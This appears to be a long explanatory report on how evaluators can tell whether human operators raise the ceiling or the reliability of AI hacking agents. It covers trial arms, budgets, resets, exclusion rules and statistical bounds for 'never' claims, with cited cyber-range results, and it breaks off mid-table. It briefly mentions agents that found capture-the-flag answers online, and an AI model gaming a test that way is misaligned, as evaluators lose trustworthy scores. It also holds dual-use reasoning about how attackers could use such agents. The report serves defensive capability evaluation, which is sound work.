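# How to separate ceiling-raising from reliability-raising by human operators in AI-driven intrusions

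## The two things an operator can add to a hacking agent

A human operator, who directs, helps or corrects an AI agent as it breaks into computer systems, can improve its results in two ways. Operators raise the agent's ceiling when they help it compromise systems that it never compromises alone. They raise its reliability when they help it succeed more often on systems that it already compromises some of the time. Evaluators who want to know how dangerous such an agent would be in the wrong hands often report a single average success rate over a set of test systems, which both kinds of help can raise by the same amount.

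### Agents, targets and attempts

A hacking agent is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to software that lets it run commands on a computer. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which such agents work. The model reasons about what to do next, runs a command and uses the output to choose the next one. The loop ends when the agent submits proof of success or exhausts its budget, which evaluators set in time, money or tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). The same technology is also used lawfully in penetration testing, where professionals attack a client's systems to find the weaknesses before criminals do. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes early copilots, which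 suggested steps to a person at the keyboard, from recent agents that carry out the whole sequence themselves.

A target is one system or challenge with a fixed, checkable definition of compromise. In capture-the-flag challenges, which come from security competitions, the agent has to retrieve a secret string called the flag, which is either right or wrong. Cyber ranges are larger targets that simulate whole networks. One of them, The Last Ones, comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. Partial progress is informative, but compromise here means completing the range.

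An attempt is one run against a freshly reset target, under a stated budget of time, tokens and operator effort. For each target, the agent-alone rate, p, is the probability that the agent compromises it in one attempt without an operator, and the team rate, q, is the probability that the same agent does so with an operator.

### Why the same agent succeeds on one run and fails on the next

AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The model finished the range in three attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. The model and the network were the same in every attempt.

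The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, the software draws one, and a different draw can lead to a different command. Fixing the setting that controls this randomness does not remove all the variation. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, attributes part of what remains to the hardware on which providers run the models. It also notes that two runs of one agent can succeed on different tasks yet have nearly the same average.

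Small differences matter more in long tasks. *ARIA* (2026), a study of an agent that tests car entertainment systems, ran six scenarios five times each. Scenarios of one to three navigation steps gave the same result every time, while those of more than seven steps were less stable. *ContractBench* (2026) fixed the clock, the random seeds and the model version, and found most of the run-to-run variation in eight tasks, while the other 25 were essentially deterministic. One of the unstable tasks was a multi-step procedure in which a single misstep spoiled everything after it. Neither study is about hacking, but an intrusion is also a long chain of dependent steps, so similar behaviour would not be surprising.

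Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, also conclude that language models are capable of penetration testing but unreliable at it, since one prototype finds different weaknesses in the same test network from run to run. They cite a researcher who gave a model the same prompt 100 times and found that it correctly identified a previously unknown flaw in eight of the runs. The model was searching source code, so 8% is not an agent-alone rate in the sense above, but it suggests how low the success rate of a real and repeatable ability can be. A target can also be so far within an agent's ability that chance hardly matters. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, in all 12 runs, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

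### What operators do

Happe and Cito describe a range of interactive use, from people who ask a chatbot for information to people who merely oversee a largely independent system. Tang and colleagues saw three forms of help in what they call pair hacking, where a person watches the agent and occasionally steps in. The person may give a short hint, change the environment (by installing a missing tool, for example), or carry out an action for the agent.

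The best agent had solved 12 of 17 new competition challenges alone. Its developers then tried the other five in pair-hacking mode and solved two. In one of those, the agent had used up its budget trying to start a program that needed a graphical display, which its environment lacked. A person told it to stop and study the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later prompted it to look at more of the code, and the agent did the rest of the work.

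Operators can also add nothing, or make the agent less effective. At the same competition, members of the weakest teams tended to hand a whole challenge back to their AI assistant repeatedly, in the same conversation and with no new instructions. Tang and colleagues liken this to playing a slot machine. It worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' requests overall. Such an operator contributes repeated attempts, and rather poor ones, because the failed attempts remain in the conversation. So q can be lower than p, and an evaluator should not assume that an operator's gain is positive.

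### Two operators with the same average

Suppose an evaluator has ten targets. Working alone, the agent compromises six of them half the time and never compromises the other four, so its mean success rate is 30%. Two operators then each work with the agent on all ten targets.

| Targets | Agent alone | With operator A | With operator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six that the agent sometimes compromises | 50% | 75% | 50% |
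| Four that the agent never compromises | 0% | 0% | 37.5% |
| Mean over all ten | 30% | 45% | 45% |

Operator A raises the success rate on the six targets from 50% to 75% but leaves the other four at 0. Over all ten, that gives 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 expected successes. Operator B leaves the six at 50%, for 3 expected successes, but raises the four from 0 to 37.5%, for another 1.5. Both teams average 45%, a gain of 15 percentage points over the agent alone, so someone who sees only the averages cannot tell the operators apart.

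Operator A's gain is pure reliability-raising because all of it comes from targets where the agent's success rate without an operator is above a stated threshold. Operator B's gain is pure ceiling-raising because it comes from targets where that rate is below the threshold. The definitions use a threshold instead of zero because no number of failures proves that a rate is exactly zero. Real operators will mostly do some of both, so the analysis has to estimate how much of the gain comes from each.

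### What more attempts can buy

On the six easier targets, the agent does not need operator A. If it succeeds half the time, two independent attempts both fail with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so at least one of them succeeds 75% of the time. That is what operator A achieves in a single attempt. On the four harder targets the same sum gives zero for two attempts and for two hundred. (Repeated attempts also drive the two teams' own results apart, which a later section works out.)

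Whether a second attempt is a good substitute for a person depends partly on price. Help Net Security, in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), gives the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy as $168 for 15.4 hours, compared with $429 for 42.6 hours with the older GPT-6 Astra. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) puts a professional tester at $60 an hour and some versions of the agent tested there at $18, so the price of another GPT-6.2 Astra run would pay for less than three hours of a professional's time. Attempts can also run in parallel, which one person cannot do. A larger token budget per attempt may serve the same purpose as more attempts. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and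 the sixth every time once AISI lifted the cap.

More attempts can substitute for an operator's added reliability only when failure has little consequence. In a test, the evaluator resets the target after each failure, but a real organisation does not reset, and its defenders may have noticed the first attempt. Happe and Cito raise this problem for covert security tests, where repeated runs could trigger detection. AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview did not penalise agents for setting off alerts. For an intruder who gets one chance at a closely monitored network, operator A's extra 25 points are valuable, and a larger agent budget cannot replace them.

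### Who could misuse the agent

An evaluator may need to judge who could use this agent to break into the ten targets. If the operators in the trial behaved like A, their skill is largely a convenience. Anyone with access to the agent and the money for two runs can get the same result on the six targets, provided that a failed run has few consequences. The barriers for a novice are then access to the model, its safeguards and the price of computing. The other four targets remain out of reach even with A's help.

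If the operators behaved like B, only people with B's skill can compromise the four harder targets, and they have to be present for every attempt. At 37.5% per attempt, compromising a hundred such targets takes about 267 attended attempts on average. The agent can compromise a hundred easier targets in about 200 attempts with nobody watching. The number of capable operators and their working hours therefore limit the harm on hard targets but not on easy ones. An evaluator who mistakes B's 45% for A's will assume novices can compromise hard targets when they can't, and will overlook what experts could do there. An evaluator who makes the reverse mistake will think expertise is necessary where running the agent a second time would be enough.

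Both p and q include the agent. Operator B may be able to compromise the four hard targets by hand, in which case the agent saves B time but doesn't let B compromise anything new. To judge how much the agent adds to the attacker, rather than how much the attacker adds to the agent, an evaluator also needs the operator's success rate without the agent. The Zero Energy results leave both questions open. According to Help Net Security, AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and noted that a human steering the agent could improve the results. Such a test also leaves out other things an attacker must do. The AISI statement that Mathur quotes lists getting into the network and evading or outpacing a security team.

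The other complication is that some ceiling gains need little skill, or need it only once. Deng and colleagues studied 200 failed runs of penetration-testing agents and classed 42% of them as capability gaps, such as a missing tool or a malformed command. Adding tool documentation to one agent raised its completion rate on 104 web challenges from 27% to 38%. If operator B contributes something like this, B can write it down, and the next person or the agent's developers can reuse it without B. The other 58% of failures persisted whatever the tools, for instance because the agent lost track of information it had found or committed too early to one line of attack. Correcting those takes judgement during the run, which is harder to pass on. Even that judgement may not stay scarce. When Deng and colleagues gave agents a way to estimate a task's difficulty, the rate of these persistent failures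 fell from 58% to 27%.

### What "never" depends on

The example depends on the claim that the agent never compromises four of the targets. Any such claim applies only to a particular version of the agent, with a particular budget and number of attempts.

What an operator can add depends on the model, and even on the version of that model. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, but a newer checkpoint, from later in the same model's training, completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The difference between models can be larger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve the range in any attempt, while the two Astra models solved it in every completed run. An operator who had steered GPT-5.6 Sol to success there would have raised its ceiling. The same operator would have had nothing to add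 to GPT-6.2 Astra, at least on that target and from that test's starting position, which a configuration error had made easier than AISI intended.

A token budget that is too small can by itself make a task look impossible for an agent that could complete it. AISI found that no model completed the cyber range The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have classed it as impossible. The Decoder reports that, in AISI's work, about 8% of cyber tasks were solved only with budgets above 10 million tokens, and some required 50 million.

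The number of attempts matters because rare successes take many tries to see. An agent that compromises a target in 8% of attempts has about a 78% chance (0.92³) of failing three times in a row, and about a 43% chance of failing ten times in a row. Tang and colleagues allowed their agents up to three attempts per challenge. The two challenges that the developers later solved in pair-hacking mode look like ceiling gains, but they could equally be ones the agent had a small chance of solving alone. A separate section covers how many failures justify the word "never", and below what success rate it applies.

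## Setting up the trials: targets, attempts and what the operator may do

To separate ceiling-raising from reliability-raising, an evaluator needs the agent's success rate on each target with and without the operator, from attempts that are otherwise alike. Keeping the attempts alike is the hard part, because an operator tends to bring extra time, extra chances and repairs to the test set-up as well as skill, and any of these can be mistaken for skill in the results.

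### Three arms

The trial needs three conditions: the agent alone, the operator alone, and the two as a team. The team rate minus the agent-alone rate gives the operator's gain. The operator-alone condition shows whether a new compromise needed both of them or whether the operator would have achieved it by hand, as may be true of operator B in the earlier example.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give a formal version of this test. They use the term synergy only when the combination is more accurate than either the human or the AI alone. Their cases are clinical yes-or-no judgements. Simple rules for combining two such judgements keep the answer whenever the human and the AI agree, so the pair cannot be right where both were wrong. An intrusion is a chain of steps, so a team can succeed where each would fail alone, for example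 if the agent manages the first six steps and the operator the seventh.

Readers of "uplift" studies should check which arms each study included. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), "uplift" most commonly means a change in human performance due to AI access. Measuring it requires comparing the team with the operator alone, which leaves out the agent-alone rate. If novices succeed 5% of the time by hand and 60% with an agent that also succeeds 60% of the time alone, the uplift is 55 points, but the operator adds nothing to the agent's success rate.

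Keeping AI out of the operator-alone arm is hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that people in such a control group may use commercial AI tools after hours to help with their tasks. In a hacking trial, this would inflate the operator-alone success rate, and a compromise that needed both the operator and AI would be credited to the operator alone.

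### Targets across the agent's whole range

The targets should range from ones the agent compromises almost every time without an operator to ones it never does. Reliability gains are easiest to see on targets between these extremes, where the success rate has room to rise, while ceiling gains can only show on targets the agent never compromises alone. Near-certain targets are still worth including because they most clearly show any drop in the success rate when an operator gets in the agent's way.

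It is easy to end up with a set made up almost entirely of tasks the AI fails. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks. The best, GPT-5.5 running in the Codex software, solved 16.1% of the tasks that involve breaking into a web application and 31.7% of those that involve spreading through a network from a first foothold. These averages do not show which tasks it solves every time and which only sometimes.

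The evaluator therefore has to run some pilot attempts with the agent alone, sort the targets by the results, and then run fresh attempts to estimate the rates. Counting the pilot attempts again would bias the estimates, since the agent may have failed every pilot attempt on some targets by chance.

Unpublished targets are preferable because both agents and operators may be able to find solutions to published ones online. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists cases of inflated scores, including some in which hacking agents found the answers to capture-the-flag challenges in online blogs.

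### How many attempts, and by whom

Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against one machine with three deliberately vulnerable services. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each pairing of model and target. With 30 runs, an estimated success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, and a comparison of two rates reliably detects only a large difference, such as 50% against 19%. Operator A from the earlier example, who raises the agent's success rate from 50% to 75%, has a medium-sized effect by the same measure, and for effects of that size Erdem advises closer to 100 runs.

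An agent can start each attempt on a target with no memory of the last, so repeating attempts with the agent alone costs only money. Repetition is much harder in the arms that include a person, because the person remembers earlier attempts. If an operator fails on a target once, works out the way in while failing, and then succeeds four times, the tally is four out of five, or 80%. But the trial has observed only one genuine attempt, which failed, and four replays.

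The clean solution is for each person to attack each target only once. Thirty attempts per target in both the team arm and the operator-alone arm would then require 60 people, which few evaluators can recruit. A more realistic design has ten operators and ten targets. Each operator attacks five targets with the agent and the other five by hand, and the evaluator rotates the assignments so that every target gets five attempts in each arm. Five attempts give little information about any one target, so the analysis has to pool data across targets and operators. But nobody sees a target twice, and strong operators don't all end up in one arm.

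If operators must repeat targets, the evaluator should record the order of their attempts and check whether success rises from early attempts to late ones. Erdem ran this kind of check on the agents, comparing each model's first 50 runs with its last 50. Claude Sonnet 4's success on one of the three services fell from 84% to 54% because of a fault at the provider. An operator's memory would instead raise the success rate, and the logs would probably show the operator going straight to a step that took hours to find the first time.

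### Equal budgets and full resets

Attempts under different budgets do not estimate the same success rate. Tang and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to $3 of computing for the first attempt at a challenge, $5 for the second and $10 for the third. This is a reasonable way to find out what an agent can eventually solve, but if an agent succeeds on the third attempt, it is not clear whether it needed another try or a larger budget.

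If an agent runs out of tokens and its operator opens a new session, the team gets a larger budget and a second attempt. The evaluator should either charge both sessions to one budget or count them as separate attempts. Elapsed time is a poor common measure, because the agent may sit idle while the operator thinks. It is simpler to give the agent the same tokens and running time in both arms and log the operator's working minutes separately. The agent's instructions and tools should also stay the same between arms. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, a 2026 study, treats both as factors that can change success rates, and its cybersecurity tests varied them to measure the effect.

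A reset has to cover everything an attempt could change. Erdem redeployed the vulnerable machine for each batch of runs, not for each run, and one of the attack tools kept a cache of earlier results that 398 of the 400 runs reused. The effect was probably small, since the cache saved an estimated 5 to 30 seconds per run. On a target where finding information is the slow part, a leftover cache could give later attempts the answer. Liu and colleagues reset the state of each task between runs, and any notes or memory the agent keeps should be reset too.

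### The scale of operator actions

Operators can do anything from pressing a key to conducting the whole attack, and the evaluator has to decide in advance which actions each team may take. The table orders these actions roughly by how much judgement the operator adds.

| Operator action | Can it make a never-solved target solvable? | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out commands that the agent proposes | Only if the agent cannot run commands itself | A script that runs the commands |
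| Restarting a hung process | Only if every attempt hangs | Agent alone with automatic restarts |
| Repairing the environment | Yes, but the repair is reusable | Agent alone in the repaired environment |
| Approving or rejecting steps | Approval no, rejection sometimes | Agent alone with automatic approval |
| Giving a hint | Yes | Agent alone |
| Choosing the strategy | Yes | Agent alone |
| Taking over | Yes, where the operator has the skill | Operator alone |

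An operator who only carries out the agent's commands adds no judgement. But if the agent cannot run commands itself, it cannot compromise any target without a person, so every success looks like a ceiling gain. Agents that run their own commands avoid this confusion. The agent in *APT-Agent* (2026), for example, needs only the target's address from a person.

An operator who approves every command adds nothing, and most people seem to approve what they are shown. Tang and colleagues logged competition players working with an AI assistant, and the players rejected fewer than 1% of the commands it suggested. The median gap between a suggestion and the player's report of the output was 23 seconds, even though most players had said beforehand that they preferred to understand code before running it. A rejection does add something, because it steers the agent away from an action, and a rejection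 with a reason is a hint.

Restarts mostly raise reliability, since the agent could have succeeded on a run that did not hang. Software can often do the same job. Erdem's test program detected when a model repeated itself three times and prompted it to move on to the next phase. Such help counts toward the agent-alone rate as long as no person provides it, and the same software should then also run in the team arm.

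Evaluators should count environment repairs separately because a repair can raise the success rate from zero to a high one while revealing little about the agent or the operator. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations of agents in which tool errors account for more than half of the failed tasks, and others in which adding missing tools often improved performance by more than 10%. Suppose the agent never compromises a target because its machine lacks one program, and the team succeeds 60% of the time after the operator installs it. The evaluator should install the program and run the agent alone again. If the agent now succeeds 60% of the time, the operator contributed only a fix that anyone can reuse, and the agent was capable of compromising the target all along. If it succeeds 20% of the time, the other 40 points came from something else the operator did, and they count as a reliability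 gain because the agent can compromise the target alone.

When evaluators ask what a skilled attacker adds, they usually mean hints and strategy. The expert players in Tang and colleagues' study stated their hypotheses about a challenge and passed on details that the assistant couldn't see. The line between giving hints and relaying information is blurry. Pasting in an error message is relaying, but picking out the one message in fifty that matters is closer to a hint.

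How much a hint helps depends heavily on where it came from. Liu and colleagues also ran their tasks with extra information taken from the benchmark's own answers. At the highest level of help, they told the system which pages of a web application were vulnerable and to what type of flaw, or gave it the network's layout and specific known weaknesses. The best system's success rate rose from 16.1% to 33.0% on the web tasks and from 31.7% to 46.3% on the network tasks. A real operator would first have to discover this perfect information. An operator who built the target, solved it before or read the solution will produce similar gains, and the evaluator will credit them to skill. One sign of such prior knowledge is a hint that mentions something neither the agent nor the operator had found during that attempt. People with prior knowledge of a target should not be its operators.

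### Separating one kind of help from another

Similar scales already exist. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles for an agent's user, from an observer, who can only watch and switch the agent off, to an operator, who does the planning and calls on the agent for help. This report uses "operator" more broadly. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) grades security tools from level 0 (no tools) to level 5 (full autonomy). Both scales classify how a whole system works, but these trials need a separate log entry for each intervention, because a single attempt can include a restart, a repair and a hint.

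Feng and colleagues also propose a procedure called assisted evaluation. The agent first works with no user, and the user then becomes more involved each round until the agent passes a threshold. This finds the least help the agent needs, which is close to what an evaluator of hacking agents wants. But each round also gives the agent another chance to succeed. With one attempt per round and a 20% chance per attempt, an agent will fail the first round and then succeed in one of the next four about 47% of the time, even if the user contributes nothing. Evaluators can address this by allowing several attempts at every level of help, on targets that are new to the operator.

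It seems worth running at least two team arms, one in which the operator may only run commands, restart processes and make repairs, and one in which the operator may do anything. Logging every action in a single team arm and sorting the attempts afterwards takes less effort but is misleading. Operators step in when an attempt is going badly, so attempts with hints could well succeed less often than attempts without them, even if the hints help.

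### Which attempts count

Some attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, and how these are counted can completely change how much an operator appears to contribute. When Erdem ran Claude Sonnet 4 100 times, an overload at its developer, Anthropic, cut short 39 of the runs. An early draft of the paper wrongly described the resulting errors as safety refusals. Claude fully compromised the machine in the other 61 runs. Three of those had recovered from the same error, so all 58 error-free runs succeeded. The agent-alone success rate is therefore 61% if the interrupted runs count as failures and 100% if they are excluded. Measured against 61%, an operator who only restarted the agent after each error would appear to add a great deal of reliability, while a rate of 100% leaves no room for improvement.

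*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of two hacking agents, counts a run only if the target worked as intended and the run ended because of the agent's own behaviour. This excludes runs with a broken network route, a service that did not start, a crash of the agent's software, a usage limit or a refusal by the model's provider. A counted run ends when the agent reaches the objective with direct evidence, when it stalls with no new finding and no really different approach, or when the system stops producing usable tasks.

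They also exclude runs that a turn or decision limit ended while the agent was still making progress, which does not suit the present purpose. If the question is what the agent can do under a stated budget, running out of budget is a failure, and dropping such runs while keeping the successes raises the success rate. Excluding refusals is more debatable. Refusals do not show a lack of skill, and Kirgis and colleagues list scoring them as failures among the ways benchmarks understate capability. But an attacker without approved access would also run into them, so it is best to report the rate with and without them.

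The rules for excluding attempts must also apply equally in every arm. Suppose the evaluator discards an attempt if the agent's software crashes while it is working alone, but in the team arm the operator restarts the software and the attempt counts. The agent-alone rate then comes only from crash-free attempts and the team rate from all attempts, which is likely to understate the operator's usefulness. Automatic restarts in both arms remove this difference. Otherwise, the evaluator should write the rules before the trial, have someone who doesn't know the outcomes apply them to successes and failures alike, replace each excluded attempt with a new one and publish the number of exclusions per arm.

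### Lovelace and colleagues' two agents

Lovelace and colleagues compared two versions of PentestGPT, a penetration-testing framework from 2024. In the older version, language models plan the attack, write the commands and interpret the output, and a person runs the commands. This version used Kimi K2.5, an openly available model run on university computers. The newer version, which used Claude Opus 4.8, works by itself. One model role chooses the next task, another carries it out, and ordinary software checks the results and determines which ones to record.

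The operator in the older system only ran what the system proposed and returned the full output, errors included, without choosing actions, correcting the model or changing the plan. The rules allowed two small exceptions. When a step needed a graphical display, the operator described what was on the screen. The operator also stopped any command after 30 minutes, or sooner if its output showed a steady pattern of failure, but never because the approach looked unpromising. Other trials could copy this protocol for a command-only arm, because it gives a human operator about as little discretion as possible.

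The targets were three public practice machines. Metasploitable 2 has many independent weaknesses, while Bob and Tr0ll each have a clear chain of steps. The researchers wrote a 14-step checklist for each of these two and credited a step only when the transcript contained direct evidence of it.

| Target | Older system, human executor, Kimi K2.5 | Newer system, no human, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
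| Metasploitable 2 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Bob | 0 of 1 (7 of 14 steps) | 3 of 3 (all steps) |
| Tr0ll | 0 of 2 (9 and 7 of 14 steps) | 3 of 3 (all steps) |

Adding a store of notes on what the agent had already explored changed no outcome. In the three stalled runs of the older system, the agent generally had the information it needed but did not act on it. On Bob, for example, it spent about six cycles on variations of one idea. The newer system, this time with Claude Opus 5, failed all three exploratory runs on a fourth, longer machine, HackTheBox Enigma. The agent used up its 60 decisions, almost all of them on exploring and testing.

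Lovelace and colleagues are clear that the comparison in the table cannot show whether the human operator made things worse. The system with an operator solved one machine and the system without one solved all three, but the model, the framework, the degree of autonomy and the handling of memory also changed. The study has no arm in which Kimi K2.5 works in the older framework without a person, and none in which the operator works alone. Even with those arms, it would have measured only the value of the operator's manual work, because the operator was not allowed to contribute anything else.

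The targets would also have limited the findings. Each system solved a given machine either every time or never, so there were no intermediate success rates where a reliability gain could show clearly. With one to five runs per condition, an intermediate success rate could also have appeared as 0% or 100%. All three machines have public walkthroughs that may be in the models' training data. The paper does not report how many people served as operator, whether they knew the machines, or how many runs the admission rules excluded.

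The stalls suggest where an operator might matter. If the older system had the right evidence but failed to commit to it, an operator allowed to choose the strategy could perhaps have helped it complete Bob or Tr0ll. Enigma looks like the better test, because the newer system has already failed there without help. Running the trial with a script, a command-only operator and an operator free to give hints, all using the same model and framework, would show how much of any gain came from the operator's insight.

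## Deciding that the agent never compromises a target alone

The newer of Lovelace and colleagues' two agents failed all three of its attempts on Enigma. An agent that compromised Enigma once in every five attempts would also fail three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). If an operator then succeeds on Enigma, the three failures are weak evidence that the operator raised the agent's ceiling. The evaluator needs to know how high the agent's success rate alone could still be after a given number of failures, and how low it has to be to count as "never".

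### What a run of failures proves

If the agent compromises a target with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The higher the rate, the less plausible a long run of failures becomes. The usual upper bound is the rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives the one-sided 95% bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

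With ten failures, 0.05^(1/10) is 0.74, so the true success rate may be as high as 26%. For small p, the rule of three puts this bound at roughly 3/n. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Straight failures | Upper bound on the rate | Rule of three | Chance of this record if the true rate is 10% |
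|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% | 73% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 35% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% | 12% |
| 30 | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% | under 0.001% |

An agent working alone has to fail 59 times in a row before the 95% upper bound on its success rate drops below 5%, and 299 times before it drops below 1%. For 0 successes in 10 attempts, the bound is 26%. Some statistical software gives 31% because it computes a two-sided interval, which allows only 2.5% for error at the upper end.

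The bound is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, and the true rate could be far lower. The last column shows the practical danger. If an evaluator makes ten attempts on each of 20 targets that the agent compromises one time in ten, about seven targets will show no success. An operator who raises the rate on all 20 from 10% to 20% will appear to have raised the ceiling on those seven.

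All of this assumes that the attempts are independent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a study of what all-zero test records can certify, describes an extreme case in which one hidden factor makes all the attempts in a campaign succeed or all of them fail. Ten failures then provide no more information than one. A provider outage like the one in Erdem's experiment could have a similar effect on a batch of runs, so spreading the attempts over several days is sensible.

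Pooling failures across targets doesn't help much either. In a joint assessment with AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser. The model never reached the most severe outcome in 41 samples, apparently one per flaw. That bounds its average success rate across the flaws at about 7%, but it barely constrains the rate on any single flaw. A model that succeeded 70% of the time on two flaws and never on the rest would still fail all 41 samples about 9% of the time.

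### Choosing the threshold

The threshold for "never" should depend on how many attempts an attacker could make. If the agent succeeds alone in 5% of attempts, an attacker has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92% chance in 50, which few people would call "never". At a 1% rate, those chances are 10% and 39%.

An evaluator can also work backwards. Suppose the claim is that an attacker who makes k attempts has less than an x chance of success. The agent's rate must then satisfy (1 − p)^k > 1 − x, and combining this with the bound above gives the number of straight failures required:

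n = k × ln 0.05 / ln(1 − x)

Showing that the attacker has less than even odds of success takes about 4.3 observed failures for every attempt the attacker could make, and showing less than a 10% chance takes about 28. For an attacker with ten attempts, the totals are 44 and 285 failures. If the first failed attempt would alert the defenders, the attacker has only one or two attempts, and nine observed failures are enough to rule out even odds.

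A strict threshold can be expensive to test. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so at that price 59 runs cost about $9,900 and 299 cost about $50,000. An evaluator who can pay for only 20 attempts per target should set the threshold at 14% or higher. Targets with no successes but too few attempts to meet the threshold belong in a third category, "unresolved".

One success doesn't show that a target's true rate is above the threshold. A target with a true rate of 1% is well below a 5% threshold, yet it will show at least one success in 59 attempts about 45% of the time. The evaluator can allow for this by planning 93 attempts and accepting up to one success, which also bounds the rate at 5%. The evaluator has to choose this plan before seeing any results. If they make 59 attempts, see one success and only then decide to continue to 93, a target whose true rate is 5% can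 be classified as "never" at either stage, and the probability of that error rises from under 5% to about 7.5%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues likewise say of their own certificates that anyone who chooses the counts or the acceptance rule after seeing results has to calibrate the combined procedure separately.

### Spending extra attempts on the doubtful targets

Most targets don't need 59 attempts. In the earlier example with ten targets, the agent compromises six of them half the time, and it has only a 0.1% chance of failing ten times in a row on each of those. So the evaluator can make ten attempts on every target and another 49 only on those with no success. If only the four hard targets need the extra attempts, the total is 296 instead of 590. Because the evaluator writes "never" only when all 59 attempts fail, stopping early after a success doesn't change the chance of wrongly applying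 it to a target the agent compromises 5% of the time.

If the evaluator keeps trying until the first success and then estimates the success rate as one divided by the number of attempts, the estimate will be too high on average. For a target with a true rate of 10%, the average estimate is 26%, because early successes give very high estimates (100% for a success on the first attempt). The evaluator should measure the rate with a fixed number of fresh attempts.

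Standard software can lead to the opposite mistake. AISI's *Early Stopping*, part of the documentation for its evaluation tool Inspect, lists skipping the remaining repetitions of a task after consistent failures as a common use. This saves money when the goal is an average score, but a "never" claim requires more attempts on those same tasks. A target abandoned after three failures could have a true success rate of 63%.

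AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a more careful tool, optstop, which keeps sampling where the estimate is uncertain and stops when it is precise enough or has stopped changing. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, since the purpose of a test may be to find a single rare success. It also records the reason for each stop and requires tasks to run in random order. In AISI's trials it cut the planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores, but those trials used public benchmarks such as maths problems and writing tasks. The tool also combines information across tasks, which is useful for estimating a group average, but a claim that the agent never compromises a particular target is easier to defend using that target's own record of failures.

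### Estimating rates too small to observe

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to estimate very small success rates without running hundreds of complete attempts. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues explained two of the DeepMind team's methods and tested them against the real success rates.

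The milestone method divides a task into ordered steps. The evaluator starts the agent at each step with the earlier ones already completed, measures how often it passes, and multiplies the pass rates to estimate its success rate on the whole task. If an agent passes each of four steps 30% of the time, the estimate is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. The agent would complete the whole task only about once in 123 full attempts, but 20 attempts at each step are usually enough to see a rate near 30%. Højmark and colleagues prove that, under the method's assumptions, the product varies less from sample to sample than a direct count of complete successes.

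Expert best-of-N is for tasks where the agent fails even the milestones. At each step the agent generates N possible next actions, and the software sorts them from most to least probable. A human expert then picks the first one that seems to make progress. Picking the option in position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of expert help, so the first option counts as 1 bit, the second as 2.6 and the third as 3.6. The estimated success rate is 2 to the power of minus the total number of bits. An expert who picks the first, third and second options in a three-step task has given 7.2 bits of help, so the agent's estimated success rate is 1 in 144.

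Højmark and colleagues chose ten tasks with strictly ordered steps, involving files, calculations and short programs, and ran them on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. They made 100 complete attempts at each task and 100 at each milestone, but only three runs per task of expert best-of-N, with 16 options at every step. Four of the tasks show the pattern:

| Task | Success in 100 complete attempts | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
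|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly doubling a number | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Calculating quantities of a gas | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Following puzzles through folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Editing and rerunning a program | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

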